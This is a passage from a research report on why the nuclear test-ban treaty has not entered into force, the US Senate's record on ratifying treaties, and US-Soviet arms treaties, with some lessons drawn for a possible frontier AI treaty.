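Tonga became the most recent state to ratify the treaty in July 2026, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), an announcement by the CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that is preparing to run the treaty. This brought the total to 179, the figure given in *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary. Nine Annex 2 states are not among the 179. Of these, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed the treaty, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not. The 35 Annex 2 states that have ratified make up 80 per cent of the list.

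Older accounts give the number of missing states as eight. CTBTO's *Happy birthday CTBT*, from around 2013, does not count Russia among them because Russia had ratified in 2000. In 2023 the Russian parliament passed a law withdrawing that ratification, and the withdrawal became formal on 2 November, according to GKToday's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Moscow's stated reason was that the United States had never ratified. An ordinary law was enough because the treaty was not in force. If it had been, Russia would have had to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

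The number of Annex 2 states that had not ratified the treaty fell from 16 in early 2000 to 13 in July 2002 and nine in 2009. In June 2009 the CTBTO's head, Tibor Tóth, said he was confident that the treaty would enter into force quickly once the right leaders were in place, according to CTBTO's *Book launch*. Indonesia ratified in 2012, but Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so the number is nine again. Total ratifications rose from 149 in 2009 to 179 in 2026, but the treaty is no closer to entering into force.

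Under Article XIV, if the treaty is not in force three years after it opened for signature, a majority of the ratifying states can ask for a conference on speeding up ratification. Canada suggested the idea in 1996, and Ramaker made it acceptable to India and others by giving assurances that such a conference could not impose sanctions. The UN disarmament office lists 13 of these conferences from 1999 to 2023, roughly one every two years, with meetings of foreign ministers in most of the years between. The conferences cannot waive the Annex 2 list and can do little except appeal to governments. A declaration from before Tonga ratified, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, welcomes the work of a youth group, a group of eminent persons and the "Friends of the CTBT". Some Annex 2 states did ratify in this period, but there is no evidence that the conferences caused them to.

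### The Senate vote of October 1999

The United States was the first country to sign the treaty, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate on 23 September 1997, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Approval needed 67 votes if all 100 senators attended, and Republicans held 55 seats. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings until Clinton submitted two unrelated agreements, the Kyoto Protocol and changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

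Little happened for nearly two years. *What Went Wrong*, published in early 2000 by the Arms Control Association, which had campaigned for the treaty, blames both sides. It criticizes Helms for stifling debate and the White House for putting other matters first and never appointing anyone to build support. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators called for hearings. Meanwhile, the Republican senator Jon Kyl was quietly collecting commitments to vote against the treaty. By his own account he had 34 by 14 September, enough to defeat it.

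The Democrats did not know this. When the Republican leader, Trent Lott, learned that they planned a resolution calling for a vote by March 2000, he proposed on 29 September that the Senate vote on the treaty itself by 7 October, with ten hours of debate. The Democrats negotiated for a few more days and accepted on 1 October. They feared that without a vote in 1999 they would have to wait until at least mid-2001, and they found it hard to refuse after demanding action all summer. The committees finished their hearings on 7 October, and the full Senate began debate the next day.

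Senators in both parties soon wanted to delay the vote. Bunn, in *Senate CTBT Rejection Not The End*, counts 62 who favoured a delay, 24 of them Republicans. But the Senate had fixed the timetable by unanimous consent, so any one senator could block a change to it. Clinton asked for a postponement in writing. Opponents also wanted him to promise that the treaty would not come back during his presidency, and he refused. The last way to avoid a vote on the treaty was to defeat the procedural motion that had to pass first, which five Republicans could have done together with the 45 Democrats. Every Republican backed the motion out of loyalty to Lott, including the four who then voted for the treaty. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48.

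### Verification and the reliability of old warheads

Opponents argued that the treaty was unverifiable because seismic instruments cannot detect underground explosions below a certain size. They said the United States would fall behind if it obeyed the ban while others tested just below that threshold. The Arms Control Association's *An American Tragedy*, an angry editorial on the vote, replied that explosions that small are useless for developing thermonuclear weapons, and that a few small secret tests are less dangerous than unlimited open ones. This reply assumes that a country with an advanced arsenal learns very little from small tests, which was the point in dispute.

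The second argument was about the American arsenal. The United States had not tested since 1992 and relied on "stockpile stewardship", a $4.5 billion-a-year programme of inspections, computer simulations and experiments on components. Lott and Kyl said that a third of the warhead designs introduced since 1958 had needed tests after deployment to correct faults, and that testing had revealed the fault in three quarters of these cases. The Arms Control Association answered with a 1996 study by the three nuclear weapons laboratories, which found that tests had revealed fewer than 1 per cent of about 830 defects identified between 1958 and 1993. Technicians had found the rest by taking sample warheads apart and examining them. Only one of the 387 tests since 1970 had detected a fault caused by ageing.

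These figures are strong evidence that a country does not need explosions to find defects. They are weaker evidence against the other half of the opponents' claim, that tests are needed to check whether a repair works. The physicist Richard Garwin responded to that point in his testimony, arguing that a part rebuilt to its original specification needs no new test because the original design has already passed one. His argument holds as long as the laboratories can reproduce the old parts and do not change the design.

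The laboratories' directors gave senators a mixed message. They testified on 7 October that the stewardship programme would not be complete until the middle of the next decade, which opponents took as proof that it might fail. In a letter the next day, they said they were confident that a fully funded programme could maintain the deterrent without testing, and that the President could withdraw from the treaty if the programme could not do so. The Democrats had attached a condition requiring him to withdraw in that case, but the Senate rejected the condition along with the treaty.

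### Merits or politics

Lott said afterwards that the vote had been about the substance of the treaty. The Ashbrook Center's *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control*, a conservative commentary from 1999, made the same argument, citing the no vote of Richard Lugar, a Republican moderate who consistently supported arms control. Bolton (1999), an official in the previous Republican administration, pronounced the treaty dead and praised the Senate for choosing strength over wishes. Supporters blamed politics, citing the bitterness left by Clinton's impeachment trial earlier that year, a rushed timetable, and a White House campaign that began only days before the vote.

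Lugar's position fits neither account neatly. He opposed the treaty on its merits, but he also complained that a process of many months had shrunk to a few days and that many senators knew little about the subject. A Republican Senate had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, after the administration and Republican leaders spent months agreeing on more than 20 conditions to meet senators' doubts. The 1999 timetable left no time for similar negotiations. If it had, some of the 24 Republicans who wanted a delay might have come to support the test ban.

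The treaty's terms also made senators' doubts harder to settle. Because it banned all tests permanently, they had to be sure that warheads would remain reliable and monitoring effective for decades. The United States had earlier sought an easy exit after ten years and permission for very small tests, which might have won votes in the Senate, but other governments would not accept these terms.

The timetable explains the date of the defeat and probably its scale, but not why Kyl could find 34 opponents before there was a timetable, or why the Senate has not voted on the treaty again in the 27 years since. The Bush administration opposed ratification but continued the moratorium on tests (Nagan and Slemmens 2010), and President Obama supported the treaty but never brought it to a vote. If the defeat had been mainly an accident, a later president would have had a good chance of reversing it.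 More likely, a stable minority of more than a third of the Senate opposed the treaty, and political misjudgement turned a stalemate into a public rejection.

### Why the holdouts wait for one another

The vote relieved pressure on other governments. In a collection of foreign reactions for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, Cirincione (1999) quoted the Indian analyst Brahma Chellaney, who said that the treaty was no longer an issue and that "India can just relax now". According to Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, an article on the lessons of her book, China has said since 1996 that it supports the treaty but has waited for the United States. Pakistan voted for the treaty in the General Assembly but said it would not sign until its regional situation allowed. Diplomats took this to mean that Pakistan would sign when India did. Russia cites American inaction.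 Egypt and its neighbours had wanted the clause mainly to bind Israel.

In theory, requiring every listed state to ratify makes it safe to ratify first. The treaty binds none of the 44 listed states until all have ratified, so China could ratify and have almost the same freedom to test as the United States. China would still have to avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose, but it already has that duty as a signatory. If the holdouts feared only being bound when their rivals were not, they could ratify in any order.

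They have other reasons to wait. A government that ratifies gives up a bargaining chip and may have to fight opponents at home, in return for a treaty that is still not in force. Each of the nine can also say, correctly, that its own ratification would not bring the treaty into force, because eight others would still be missing. The last holdout could not say this, but no state has an incentive to help create that situation. Some may want to keep the option of testing whatever their rivals do, and waiting for others lets them keep it without saying so.

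During the talks, several delegations suggested linking rivals more directly by letting a state ratify on condition that the treaty would not bind it until a particular other state had also ratified. Pakistan could have made its consent depend on India's without holding up everyone else. No government formally proposed the idea.

### What works without entry into force

On 19 November 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna, which has now spent 30 years preparing the treaty's institutions. All signatories belong to it, and its secretariat runs a network designed to have 337 facilities, which monitor for explosions underground, underwater and in the air and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. More than 85 per cent of them were operating by about 2013. The network's detectors for radioactive noble gases, which negotiators had nearly left out, helped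 to identify North Korea's first underground test.

The arrangement resembles one Austria proposed in 1995. Under its plan, if the treaty was not in force two years after the first ratification, the states that had ratified could decide to apply all or part of it provisionally. The United States objected that provisional application would lack full legal force, so inspectors could not enter a suspected violator's territory without its cooperation. The monitoring network went ahead anyway, but the signatories still have no right to on-site inspections. Once the treaty is in force, a party could request an inspection, which would go ahead if at least 30 members of the treaty's executive council voted for it.

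The treaty is not in force, so the ban itself rests on voluntary moratoria. The United States has not tested since 1992, and China announced its moratorium on 30 July 1996, the day after its last test. States had set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the treaty, but only India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three Annex 2 states that never signed, are known to have tested since it opened for signature. The treaty is not the only reason for this restraint, because some of the moratoria came first and governments that had already decided to stop testing were the most likely to sign.

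The lack of inspections matters most for very small explosions. The five nuclear-weapon states all understand the treaty to ban any test that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however weak. Early in 2026 the United States alleged that China had conducted a very low-yield test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told a UN briefing in October 2026 that data from the monitoring network and civilian seismic stations are inconclusive. An inspection soon after the event might have settled the question, though China's opponents would first have needed 30 votes. By the time of the accusation, almost six years later, most physical evidence would have been gone. The United States has since tried to improve its ability to detect such tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026)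 reports that it set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a "decoupled" test, in which a large cavity muffles the shock.

### Threats to resume testing

The moratoria have been in doubt since late 2025, when President Trump said he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), two arms control specialists, noted in the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear tests and that it was unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile trials. Later statements by his vice-president and defence secretary did not clear this up. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Russia also threatened to test. Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny.

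Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could use the opportunity to catch up. That would hurt the United States more than most, because it has conducted more than half of all nuclear explosions and has the most data from them. As of September 2026, the administration had taken no active steps towards a test that year, though Kimball believed it was still exploring the option.

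In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American agency responsible for nuclear warheads, suggested that the United States, Russia and China could build confidence by observing one another's subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but produce no chain reaction. Visitors would bring radiation detectors to confirm that none had occurred. The visits would need only the agreement of the states involved, so they could begin before all 44 ratifications were complete.

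A government that decided to test a nuclear weapon would face few legal obstacles. The United States could end its duty as a signatory by sending a letter, as it did for the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019.

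## The United States Senate's record on treaties

The Senate's defeat of the test-ban treaty in 1999 was unusual because most treaties that the United States signs but does not join never reach a vote. At least one has waited for more than half a century. Senators have rejected little more than 1 per cent of the treaties they have voted on.

### From signature to the President's ratification

After the United States signs a treaty, the Secretary of State submits it to the President with an analysis of its terms. The President has no deadline for sending it to the Senate. The letter of transmittal usually endorses the treaty, so the President may lose some credibility if the treaty then stalls.

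The Senate refers almost every treaty, whatever its subject, to the Foreign Relations Committee. The committee can report it to the full Senate favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or it can do nothing. Its chairman decides whether and when to hold hearings. *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice* (Buys 2014) reports that Jesse Helms used the chairmanship to stall or block several treaties besides the test ban. If the committee reports a treaty, the majority leader arranges for the Senate to consider it.

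On the floor, senators can amend the text or attach conditions by a simple majority. A reservation changes U.S. obligations under the treaty, so the other parties must accept it, while an understanding only records how the United States interprets a provision. Debate can go on indefinitely unless the Senate votes to end it (cloture), which normally takes 60 votes. The final vote, on approval, requires a two-thirds majority. A president who finds the Senate's conditions unacceptable can reopen talks with the other parties instead of ratifying.

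Unlike bills, treaties stay pending when a two-year Congress ends. But according to the Congressional Research Service, if the Foreign Relations Committee has reported a treaty and the full Senate has not finished with it by then, the treaty returns to the committee, which must report it again. This can happen repeatedly even to treaties with little opposition. Two of the four tax protocols that reached the floor in 2019 had cleared the committee without objection in four successive Congresses.

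To end consideration of a treaty for good, the Senate can postpone it indefinitely, but this takes a two-thirds majority, as approval does. The Senate can also return treaties to the President by a simple resolution, and in 1937, 1947 and 1952 it sent back many old ones, some from as early as 1910. But it usually has little reason to do either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a study for the Foreign Relations Committee, senators almost always prefer to leave a doubtful treaty without a vote, because a public rejection would embarrass American negotiators and make the country look divided. In 2006 the committee's list, the U.S. Senate's *Treaties*, still began with a labour convention on the right to organise that the President had sent in August 1949.

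### Approval rates by vote and by signature

The Senate had approved 1,523 treaties and rejected 21 by 1999, according to the National Archives' *Panama Canal Treaty*. That is an approval rate of 98.6 per cent. Rejections have remained rare since then, though the Senate voted down a UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities in 2012. Woolf (2015), in *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements*, cites one analyst's tally of 22 rejections in American history and another 108 treaties that the Senate blocked by refusing to vote. Counting the blocked treaties as failures lowers the approval rate to about 92 per cent.

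The rate is lower still when measured from signature. No official list exists of treaties that the United States has signed but the President has never sent to the Senate, so the political scientists Kelley and Pevehouse compiled one for *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (2015), using several treaty databases and checking the result with the State Department. They found 352 signed multilateral treaties that needed the Senate's consent. Presidents had sent 320 of them (91 per cent) to the Senate, and the United States had ratified roughly three quarters of the 352.

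| Treaties counted | Approved or ratified | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All treaties the Senate had voted on by 1999 | 1,523 of 1,544 | 99% |
| The same, plus treaties blocked without a vote | 1,523 of about 1,650 | 92% |
| Multilateral treaties sent to the Senate | About 264 of 320 | 83% |
| Multilateral treaties signed | About 264 of 352 | 75% |

The last two rows leave out bilateral treaties, which raise the Senate's overall rate. Kelley and Pevehouse calculate that 88 per cent of the bilateral treaties that presidents sent to the Senate between 1967 and 2011 dealt with five subjects: consulates, property or copyright, tax, investment and extradition. Many follow a standard format, and the Senate often approves several in one vote. Its record on extradition treaties is weak evidence of how it would treat an arms agreement with a rival.

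Of the roughly 88 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed but not ratified, 32 had never been sent to the Senate. Hardly any of the others failed in a vote, because Patrick (2014), in *More Treaty Gridlock*, counts only four outright rejections of treaties since the Second World War. The three-quarters rate is also provisional, because the Senate may still approve some of the pending treaties.

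On average, treaties took about 1.8 years to get from signature to the Senate and another two years to win approval. These averages exclude treaties that are still waiting. The longest completed wait in the Senate was 41 years, but by 2006 the labour convention of 1949 had been pending there for more than 56. Forecasting that a newly signed treaty will take four years therefore assumes that it will be approved.

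### Why treaties with enough support still wait

The two-thirds rule explains many failures but not all. President Clinton sent the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to the Senate in 1994, and every later president up to Kelley and Pevehouse's study listed it as a priority. The Senate never approved it, even though more than two thirds of senators supported it at times. As a senator, Barack Obama signed a letter urging President Bush to send the tobacco convention to the Senate. Six years into his own presidency, Obama had not sent it either.

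Kelley and Pevehouse explain such cases by opportunity cost, the value of whatever else a politician could have done with the same time and effort. The Senate has few hours free of routine business, and a treaty uses some of them. Opponents too few to defeat a treaty can still raise its opportunity cost by threatening to prolong the debate. Senator Richard Lugar complained in 2009 that leaders of both parties were reluctant to cut off such debates because they wanted the time for matters with more domestic appeal. A State Department official told Kelley in an interview that "treaties don't have a constituency," and they seldom help politicians win elections.

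If the theory is right, treaties should move more slowly when there is more to gain from domestic legislation. Kelley and Pevehouse tested this with survival models, which estimate how likely a pending treaty is to advance in a given year. Unlike the simple averages, these models use data on treaties that are still pending.

Kelley and Pevehouse's most surprising result is that presidents send treaties to the Senate more slowly when their party is strong in Congress, even though approval should be easier then. When the president's party held a majority, presidents transmitted about 16 per cent of the available treaties in a year, against 20 per cent when it did not. Presidents with high approval ratings were also slower. Kelley and Pevehouse argue that a president with a friendly Congress can pass domestic laws and does not want to spend time on treaties.

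The president's support made no clear difference on its own in the Senate, but the timing of elections did. The Senate approved an average of 8.5 multilateral treaties in presidential election years, when it passes little contentious domestic legislation, compared with 5.5 in midterm election years and 4.2 in years without a national election. Treaties that required new domestic laws took about 40 per cent longer to win approval, and the delay was longer when the president's party held more seats in Congress, as the theory predicts.

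Kelley and Pevehouse's findings count against the rival explanation that presidents hurry to secure a legacy before they leave office. They found that the Senate acted no faster in a president's final year than in a year when the president was seeking re-election, and that presidents did not send treaties to the Senate any faster near the end of their terms.

The evidence for the theory is indirect. Kelley and Pevehouse infer what presidents and senators were thinking from seats, approval ratings and election dates. The simple difference between 16 and 20 per cent narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, although the result is much stronger once the models allow for other factors. Presidents with large majorities may also sign more ambitious treaties that take longer to prepare, and the models control for a treaty's broad subject but not its ambition. They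 also convert some results into years, such as a six-year delay for treaties that need new laws. But those figures describe a human rights treaty, the slowest kind, under a Republican president, so the percentages are a better guide to other treaties.

Competing priorities probably matter most for treaties that a president supports but does not regard as urgent. A frontier AI treaty would be less likely to stall for that reason if the president who signed it had made it a central aim. However, it would probably need new laws, since the government would have to control what private companies develop, and the Senate has been slower with treaties that need new laws.

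### Whether arms control treaties fare worse

As a category, multilateral arms control treaties do not wait unusually long. In Kelley and Pevehouse's models, presidents transmitted them to the Senate about as quickly as environmental treaties, the comparison group. Arms control treaties then seemed to move somewhat faster in the Senate, but the difference was significant only at the loose 10 per cent level, and in just one of three versions of the model. Human rights treaties, by contrast, took on average over 15 years longer than environmental ones.

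These results exclude every bilateral treaty with Moscow. They also group all multilateral arms control treaties together, although a ban on placing nuclear weapons on the seabed restricts the United States much less than a ban on testing them. The category average may therefore hide how difficult it is to ratify treaties that impose real limits.

Woolf covers around 20 arms control agreements, including bilateral treaties, that the United States signed in the 60 years to 2015 and that affected its weapons programmes or military activities. The Senate voted down only the test ban. It postponed votes on three others that it would probably have rejected: SALT II, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. It later approved the last two, although negotiating stricter verification with the Soviet Union delayed the 1974 treaty by nearly 15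 years. Two of about 20 agreements therefore failed permanently, which suggests a success rate near 90 per cent.

A broader count covers 24 American decisions on arms control treaties from 1963 to 2021, including decisions to withdraw or not to sign. The United States supported the treaty in 15 cases and opposed or abandoned it in nine:

- It withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which allows observation flights.
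- It refused to sign the bans on anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons.
- It signed but did not ratify SALT II, the test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty.

Only the last three failed between signature and ratification. If the withdrawals, the refusals and the 2021 extension of the New START treaty with Russia are excluded, the United States ratified about four in five of the treaties it signed. This is slightly below the rate from Woolf's list, partly because this count includes the Arms Trade Treaty.

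Four conditions account for most of the 24 decisions: the president's party, the strength of conservatives in the Senate, whether the Cold War was still on, and whether the treaty was reciprocal, meaning that it included the other major powers and limited them at least as strictly as the United States. Under Democratic presidents, the United States joined reciprocal treaties and stayed out of the others. Republican presidents generally supported treaties during the Cold War, when Senate conservatives were weaker, and opposed them once conservatives became strong. These patterns fit 21 of the 24 decisions. Republican presidents made the other three. All four conditions were the same each time, yet two of the decisions were to conclude treaties with Moscow and one was to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

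The fit is less impressive than it looks, because four yes-or-no conditions allow 16 combinations and there are only 24 cases to test them with. Some of the classifications are also debatable. SALT II counts as lacking reciprocity because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan seemed to violate its spirit, while the Partial Test Ban Treaty has to count as reciprocal even though France and China stayed out. Reciprocity still plausibly matters. Opponents of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty feared one-sided restraint in 1999, and senators could raise the same objection to an AI treaty that China had not joined or that inspectors could not verify.

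In roll-call votes, few senators opposed the arms control treaties that reached the floor. The Senate held 33 such votes on security treaties between 1948 and 2020. On average, 8.5 per cent of senators voted against treaties on strategic weapons (long-range nuclear arms and defences against them), and 9.6 per cent voted against other arms control treaties. Blocking a treaty takes more than a third of the votes. The share of votes against was significantly higher under Democratic presidents, but it did not rise steadily over time. Because leaders avoid votes they expect to lose, these averages understate opposition to arms control treaties in general. They also omit treaties that passed without a recorded vote, which were mostly uncontroversial.

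### Fewer treaties since the 1990s

All these rates come largely from a period when the United States concluded far more treaties than it does now. According to Buys, it became a party to 105 multilateral treaties in the 1990s and 62 in the following decade. Buys suggests that the end of the Cold War encouraged cooperation and that the attacks of September 2001 turned attention to security. The number fell even though the United States was attaching reservations and similar conditions more often. It attached them to 11 or 12 per cent of the multilateral treaties it joined in the 1960s and 1970s and to 34 per cent in the 2000s.

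Patrick reports that presidents sent the Senate an average of 31.6 treaties per two-year Congress from 1949 to 2008, but only eight per Congress in Obama's first term. The Senate approved 510 of 850 treaties within a year between 1949 and 2000, but only one that quickly between 2009 and 2012. Patrick mainly blames Republicans' growing hostility to treaties, but he also criticises the White House for using its political capital on domestic laws. The second explanation resembles Kelley and Pevehouse's theory, although their models stop at 2008 and so do not test it on Obama.

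The Senate's record, *Treaties with Floor Status Actions in the Current Congress*, shows that it approved four treaties between January 2021 and November 2022: an agreement on Pacific fisheries, the protocols admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO, an extradition agreement with Croatia, and the Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The NATO protocols passed by 95 votes to one, 23 days after the President sent them to the Senate. The Kigali Amendment passed by 69 votes to 27, five more than it needed, almost six years after governments adopted it. The fisheries agreement had been pending in the Senate for nearly four years.

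The Senate has received fewer treaties since. In August 2026 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties* listed two from the Congress of 2023–2025 and one, on legal assistance with the United Arab Emirates, from the Congress that began in January 2025. The list is incomplete, since it omits the NATO protocols of 2022, but the true numbers are probably still far below the old average. The list also includes a tax convention that the United States and Chile signed in February 2010, and dates the last action on it to June 2023.

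The NATO vote shows that the Senate can still act within weeks when a treaty is urgent and has support in both parties. But none of the four treaties it approved in 2021 and 2022 limited American weapons. The last treaty it approved that did was New START, in 2010, so there is no recent evidence of how senators would vote on such a treaty.

### Executive agreements

A president can also bind the United States without a two-thirds vote. Of the 259 multilateral agreements the country entered between 1980 and 1991, only 79 were treaties in the constitutional sense. The rest were executive agreements, which are just as binding under international law. An executive agreement can be based on an earlier treaty, on the president's own powers, or on a law that both houses of Congress pass by simple majority. The last kind is known as a congressional-executive agreement.

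Executive agreements are now far more common than treaties. *International Commitments* (2026), a report by Congress's auditing office, the GAO, counts 311 international agreements and significant non-binding instruments that the State Department reported to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025, nearly a third of them late.

Arms control is a partial exception. Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, the President may not commit the United States to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments to a militarily significant degree except by treaty or with further legislation from Congress. The Senate has also insisted that most arms control agreements be submitted to it as treaties.

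The main precedent for using legislation instead is the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers for five years. President Nixon signed it and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. He submitted the treaty to the Senate but asked both houses to approve the Interim Agreement by joint resolution, which they did that September. The agreement entered into force on 3 October, a little over four months after signature. It allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, and Congress used the resolution to demand that no future treaty set lower limits for the United States.

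A joint resolution is easier to pass than a treaty, but not by much. Opponents in the Senate can usually force a cloture vote, so 41 senators can stop a resolution, compared with 34 for a treaty. A resolution also needs a majority in the House of Representatives. The test-ban treaty received 48 votes in 1999 and would have failed even under a simple-majority rule. Kelley and Pevehouse note that negotiators usually settle an agreement's legal form at the start of the talks, so a president cannot easily switch to a joint resolution after counting votes in the Senate.

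The 1961 law might not apply to every agreement on AI. It covers armed forces and armaments, and a limit on the models that private companies train does not clearly concern either. If the law did not apply, the President might have more freedom to choose the agreement's form, but would still need legislation to enforce it on companies unless existing laws gave the government that power. An agreement that also restricted military AI would be more likely to fall under the 1961 law.

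Critics argue that executive agreements are less durable than treaties because a new president can abandon commitments the Senate never approved. Their usual example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Trump left in 2018. But that deal was a political commitment, which is weaker than an executive agreement.

The Senate's consent does not prevent withdrawal either. The Constitution contains no procedure for leaving a treaty, and presidents have done so on their own authority. President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and the Supreme Court declined to review his decision. Presidents also withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile, INF and Open Skies treaties, all of which the Senate had approved.

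Those treaties did last much longer than the deal with Iran. The United States stayed in the first two for about three decades each and in Open Skies for almost 19 years. But the comparison does not show how much legal form mattered, because presidents tend to avoid the Senate when they lack the votes. Whatever its legal form, an agreement that fewer than 67 senators would support starts with more opponents, and one of them may become president.

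## Arms treaties between Moscow and the West

Between 1972 and 2010, the United States signed nine treaties with the Soviet Union or Russia that limited nuclear weapons, nuclear explosions or missile defences. Seven of them (78 per cent) entered into force. All nine are closer precedents for a frontier AI treaty than most treaties open to all states, because each limited two rival powers and needed both to ratify.

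### Nine treaties from 1972 to 2010

The table below shows what happened to each treaty. The Senate votes come from *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018), and most of the dates from 1991 onwards come from the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025).

| Treaty | Signed | Senate vote | Entered into force | Delay in days | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
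| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 26 May 1972 | 88–2 (1972) | 3 Oct 1972 | 130 | US withdrew, 13 Jun 2002 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 3 Jul 1974 | 98–0 (1990) | 11 Dec 1990 | 6,005 | Still in force |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 28 May 1976 | 98–0 (1990) | 11 Dec 1990 | 5,310 | Still in force |
| SALT II | 18 Jun 1979 | None | Never | – | – |
| INF Treaty | 8 Dec 1987 | 93–5 (1988) | 1 Jun 1988 | 176 | US withdrew, 2 Aug 2019 |
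| START I | 31 Jul 1991 | 93–6 (1992) | 5 Dec 1994 | 1,223 | Expired, 5 Dec 2009 |
| START II | 3 Jan 1993 | 87–4 (1996) | Never | – | – |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) | 24 May 2002 | 95–0 (2003) | 1 Jun 2003 | 373 | Replaced, 5 Feb 2011 |
| New START | 8 Apr 2010 | 71–26 (2010) | 5 Feb 2011 | 303 | Expired, 5 Feb 2026 |

With only nine cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 40 to 97 per cent. The rate also depends on what counts as a separate treaty. The two treaties on underground explosions went through the Senate together, and counting them as one gives six of eight (75 per cent). Adding the SALT I Interim Agreement, which Congress approved by joint resolution, gives eight of ten (80 per cent). The table leaves out amendments, some of which failed. In September 1997, for example, the two governments signed agreements on how the ABM Treaty applied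 to defences against shorter-range missiles, but no president sent them to the Senate.

The seven treaties that entered into force took a median of 373 days from signature, about seven months less than the universal treaties. The mean was more than five years because the two treaties on underground explosions took so long. Of the nine treaties signed, three were in force within a year, four within two years and five within five years (56 per cent, compared with 88 per cent of the universal treaties). When both governments still wanted a treaty, they could finish ratifying it in months.

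The Senate approved eight of the nine treaties and rejected none. Two never entered into force. SALT II failed in Washington, while START II won 87 Senate votes but failed because of a condition the Russian parliament attached. A forecast based only on the Senate's record would not account for that kind of failure.

### Sixteen years for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It banned underground weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It did not cover explosions for civilian purposes such as digging canals, so the two governments negotiated the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty to close the gap. President Ford sent both treaties to the Senate in 1976.

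They then stalled under President Carter, who preferred to negotiate a ban on all tests, and President Reagan, who doubted that the United States could verify the limit. Reagan had doubts because estimates of an explosion's size from distant seismic stations were uncertain and his administration suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. In 1988 each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare methods. New protocols in June 1990 allowed such on-site measurements, and the Senate approved both treaties unanimously that September.

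Both countries informally agreed to observe the limit from 1976, according to PBS News Hour's *International Treaties* (2010). The treaty therefore restrained testing to some extent for 14 years before it entered into force, but during that time neither side could use it to inspect the other's tests and settle suspicions of cheating.

### SALT II and the cost of delay

SALT II took seven years to negotiate. It allowed each country 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the start of 1981, with lower limits for missiles that carried several warheads. Some critics complained that the ceilings were about the same as existing forces and would not slow the arms race. Others feared that the Soviet Union's large land-based missiles could carry enough warheads to destroy all American land-based missiles in a first strike.

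Kreps and colleagues argue that the SALT II treaty came close to approval, though historians often treat it as doomed. In November 1978, seven months before Carter signed it, a White House official calculated that Carter would have to win over 20 of 24 undecided senators. By August 1979, hearings had improved the treaty's prospects enough for one opponent to tell a reporter that he smelled ratification. Then news broke of a Soviet brigade in Cuba, which had been there since the missile crisis of 1962. The dispute delayed the hearings and made senators doubt that American intelligence could detect violations. Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in early November, and the Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by only nine votes to six that month. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December, Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration.

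Kreps and colleagues cite a book on the SALT II debate by the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who concludes that the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in the second half of August 1979. Nobody can test that claim, but none of the events that prevented ratification changed the treaty's terms. Each month that passed after signature without a vote exposed the treaty to another crisis, and some of those crises concerned Soviet behaviour in places the treaty did not cover.

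Even so, both governments largely kept within SALT II's limits for years, each saying it would do so as long as the other did. The United States deliberately exceeded one of the limits in November 1986, almost a year after the treaty would have expired. Restraint was easy because the ceilings were close to what each side already had, and satellites could count most of the launchers. But neither side formally implemented the treaty, so it did not produce the reductions that the lower ceiling would have required.

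### Conditions attached to START I and START II

START I, which limited each side to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules, nearly failed because the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it. About 70 per cent of Soviet long-range nuclear weapons were in Russia, and the rest were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. A protocol of May 1992 made all four republics parties to the treaty, which then needed five ratifications instead of two.

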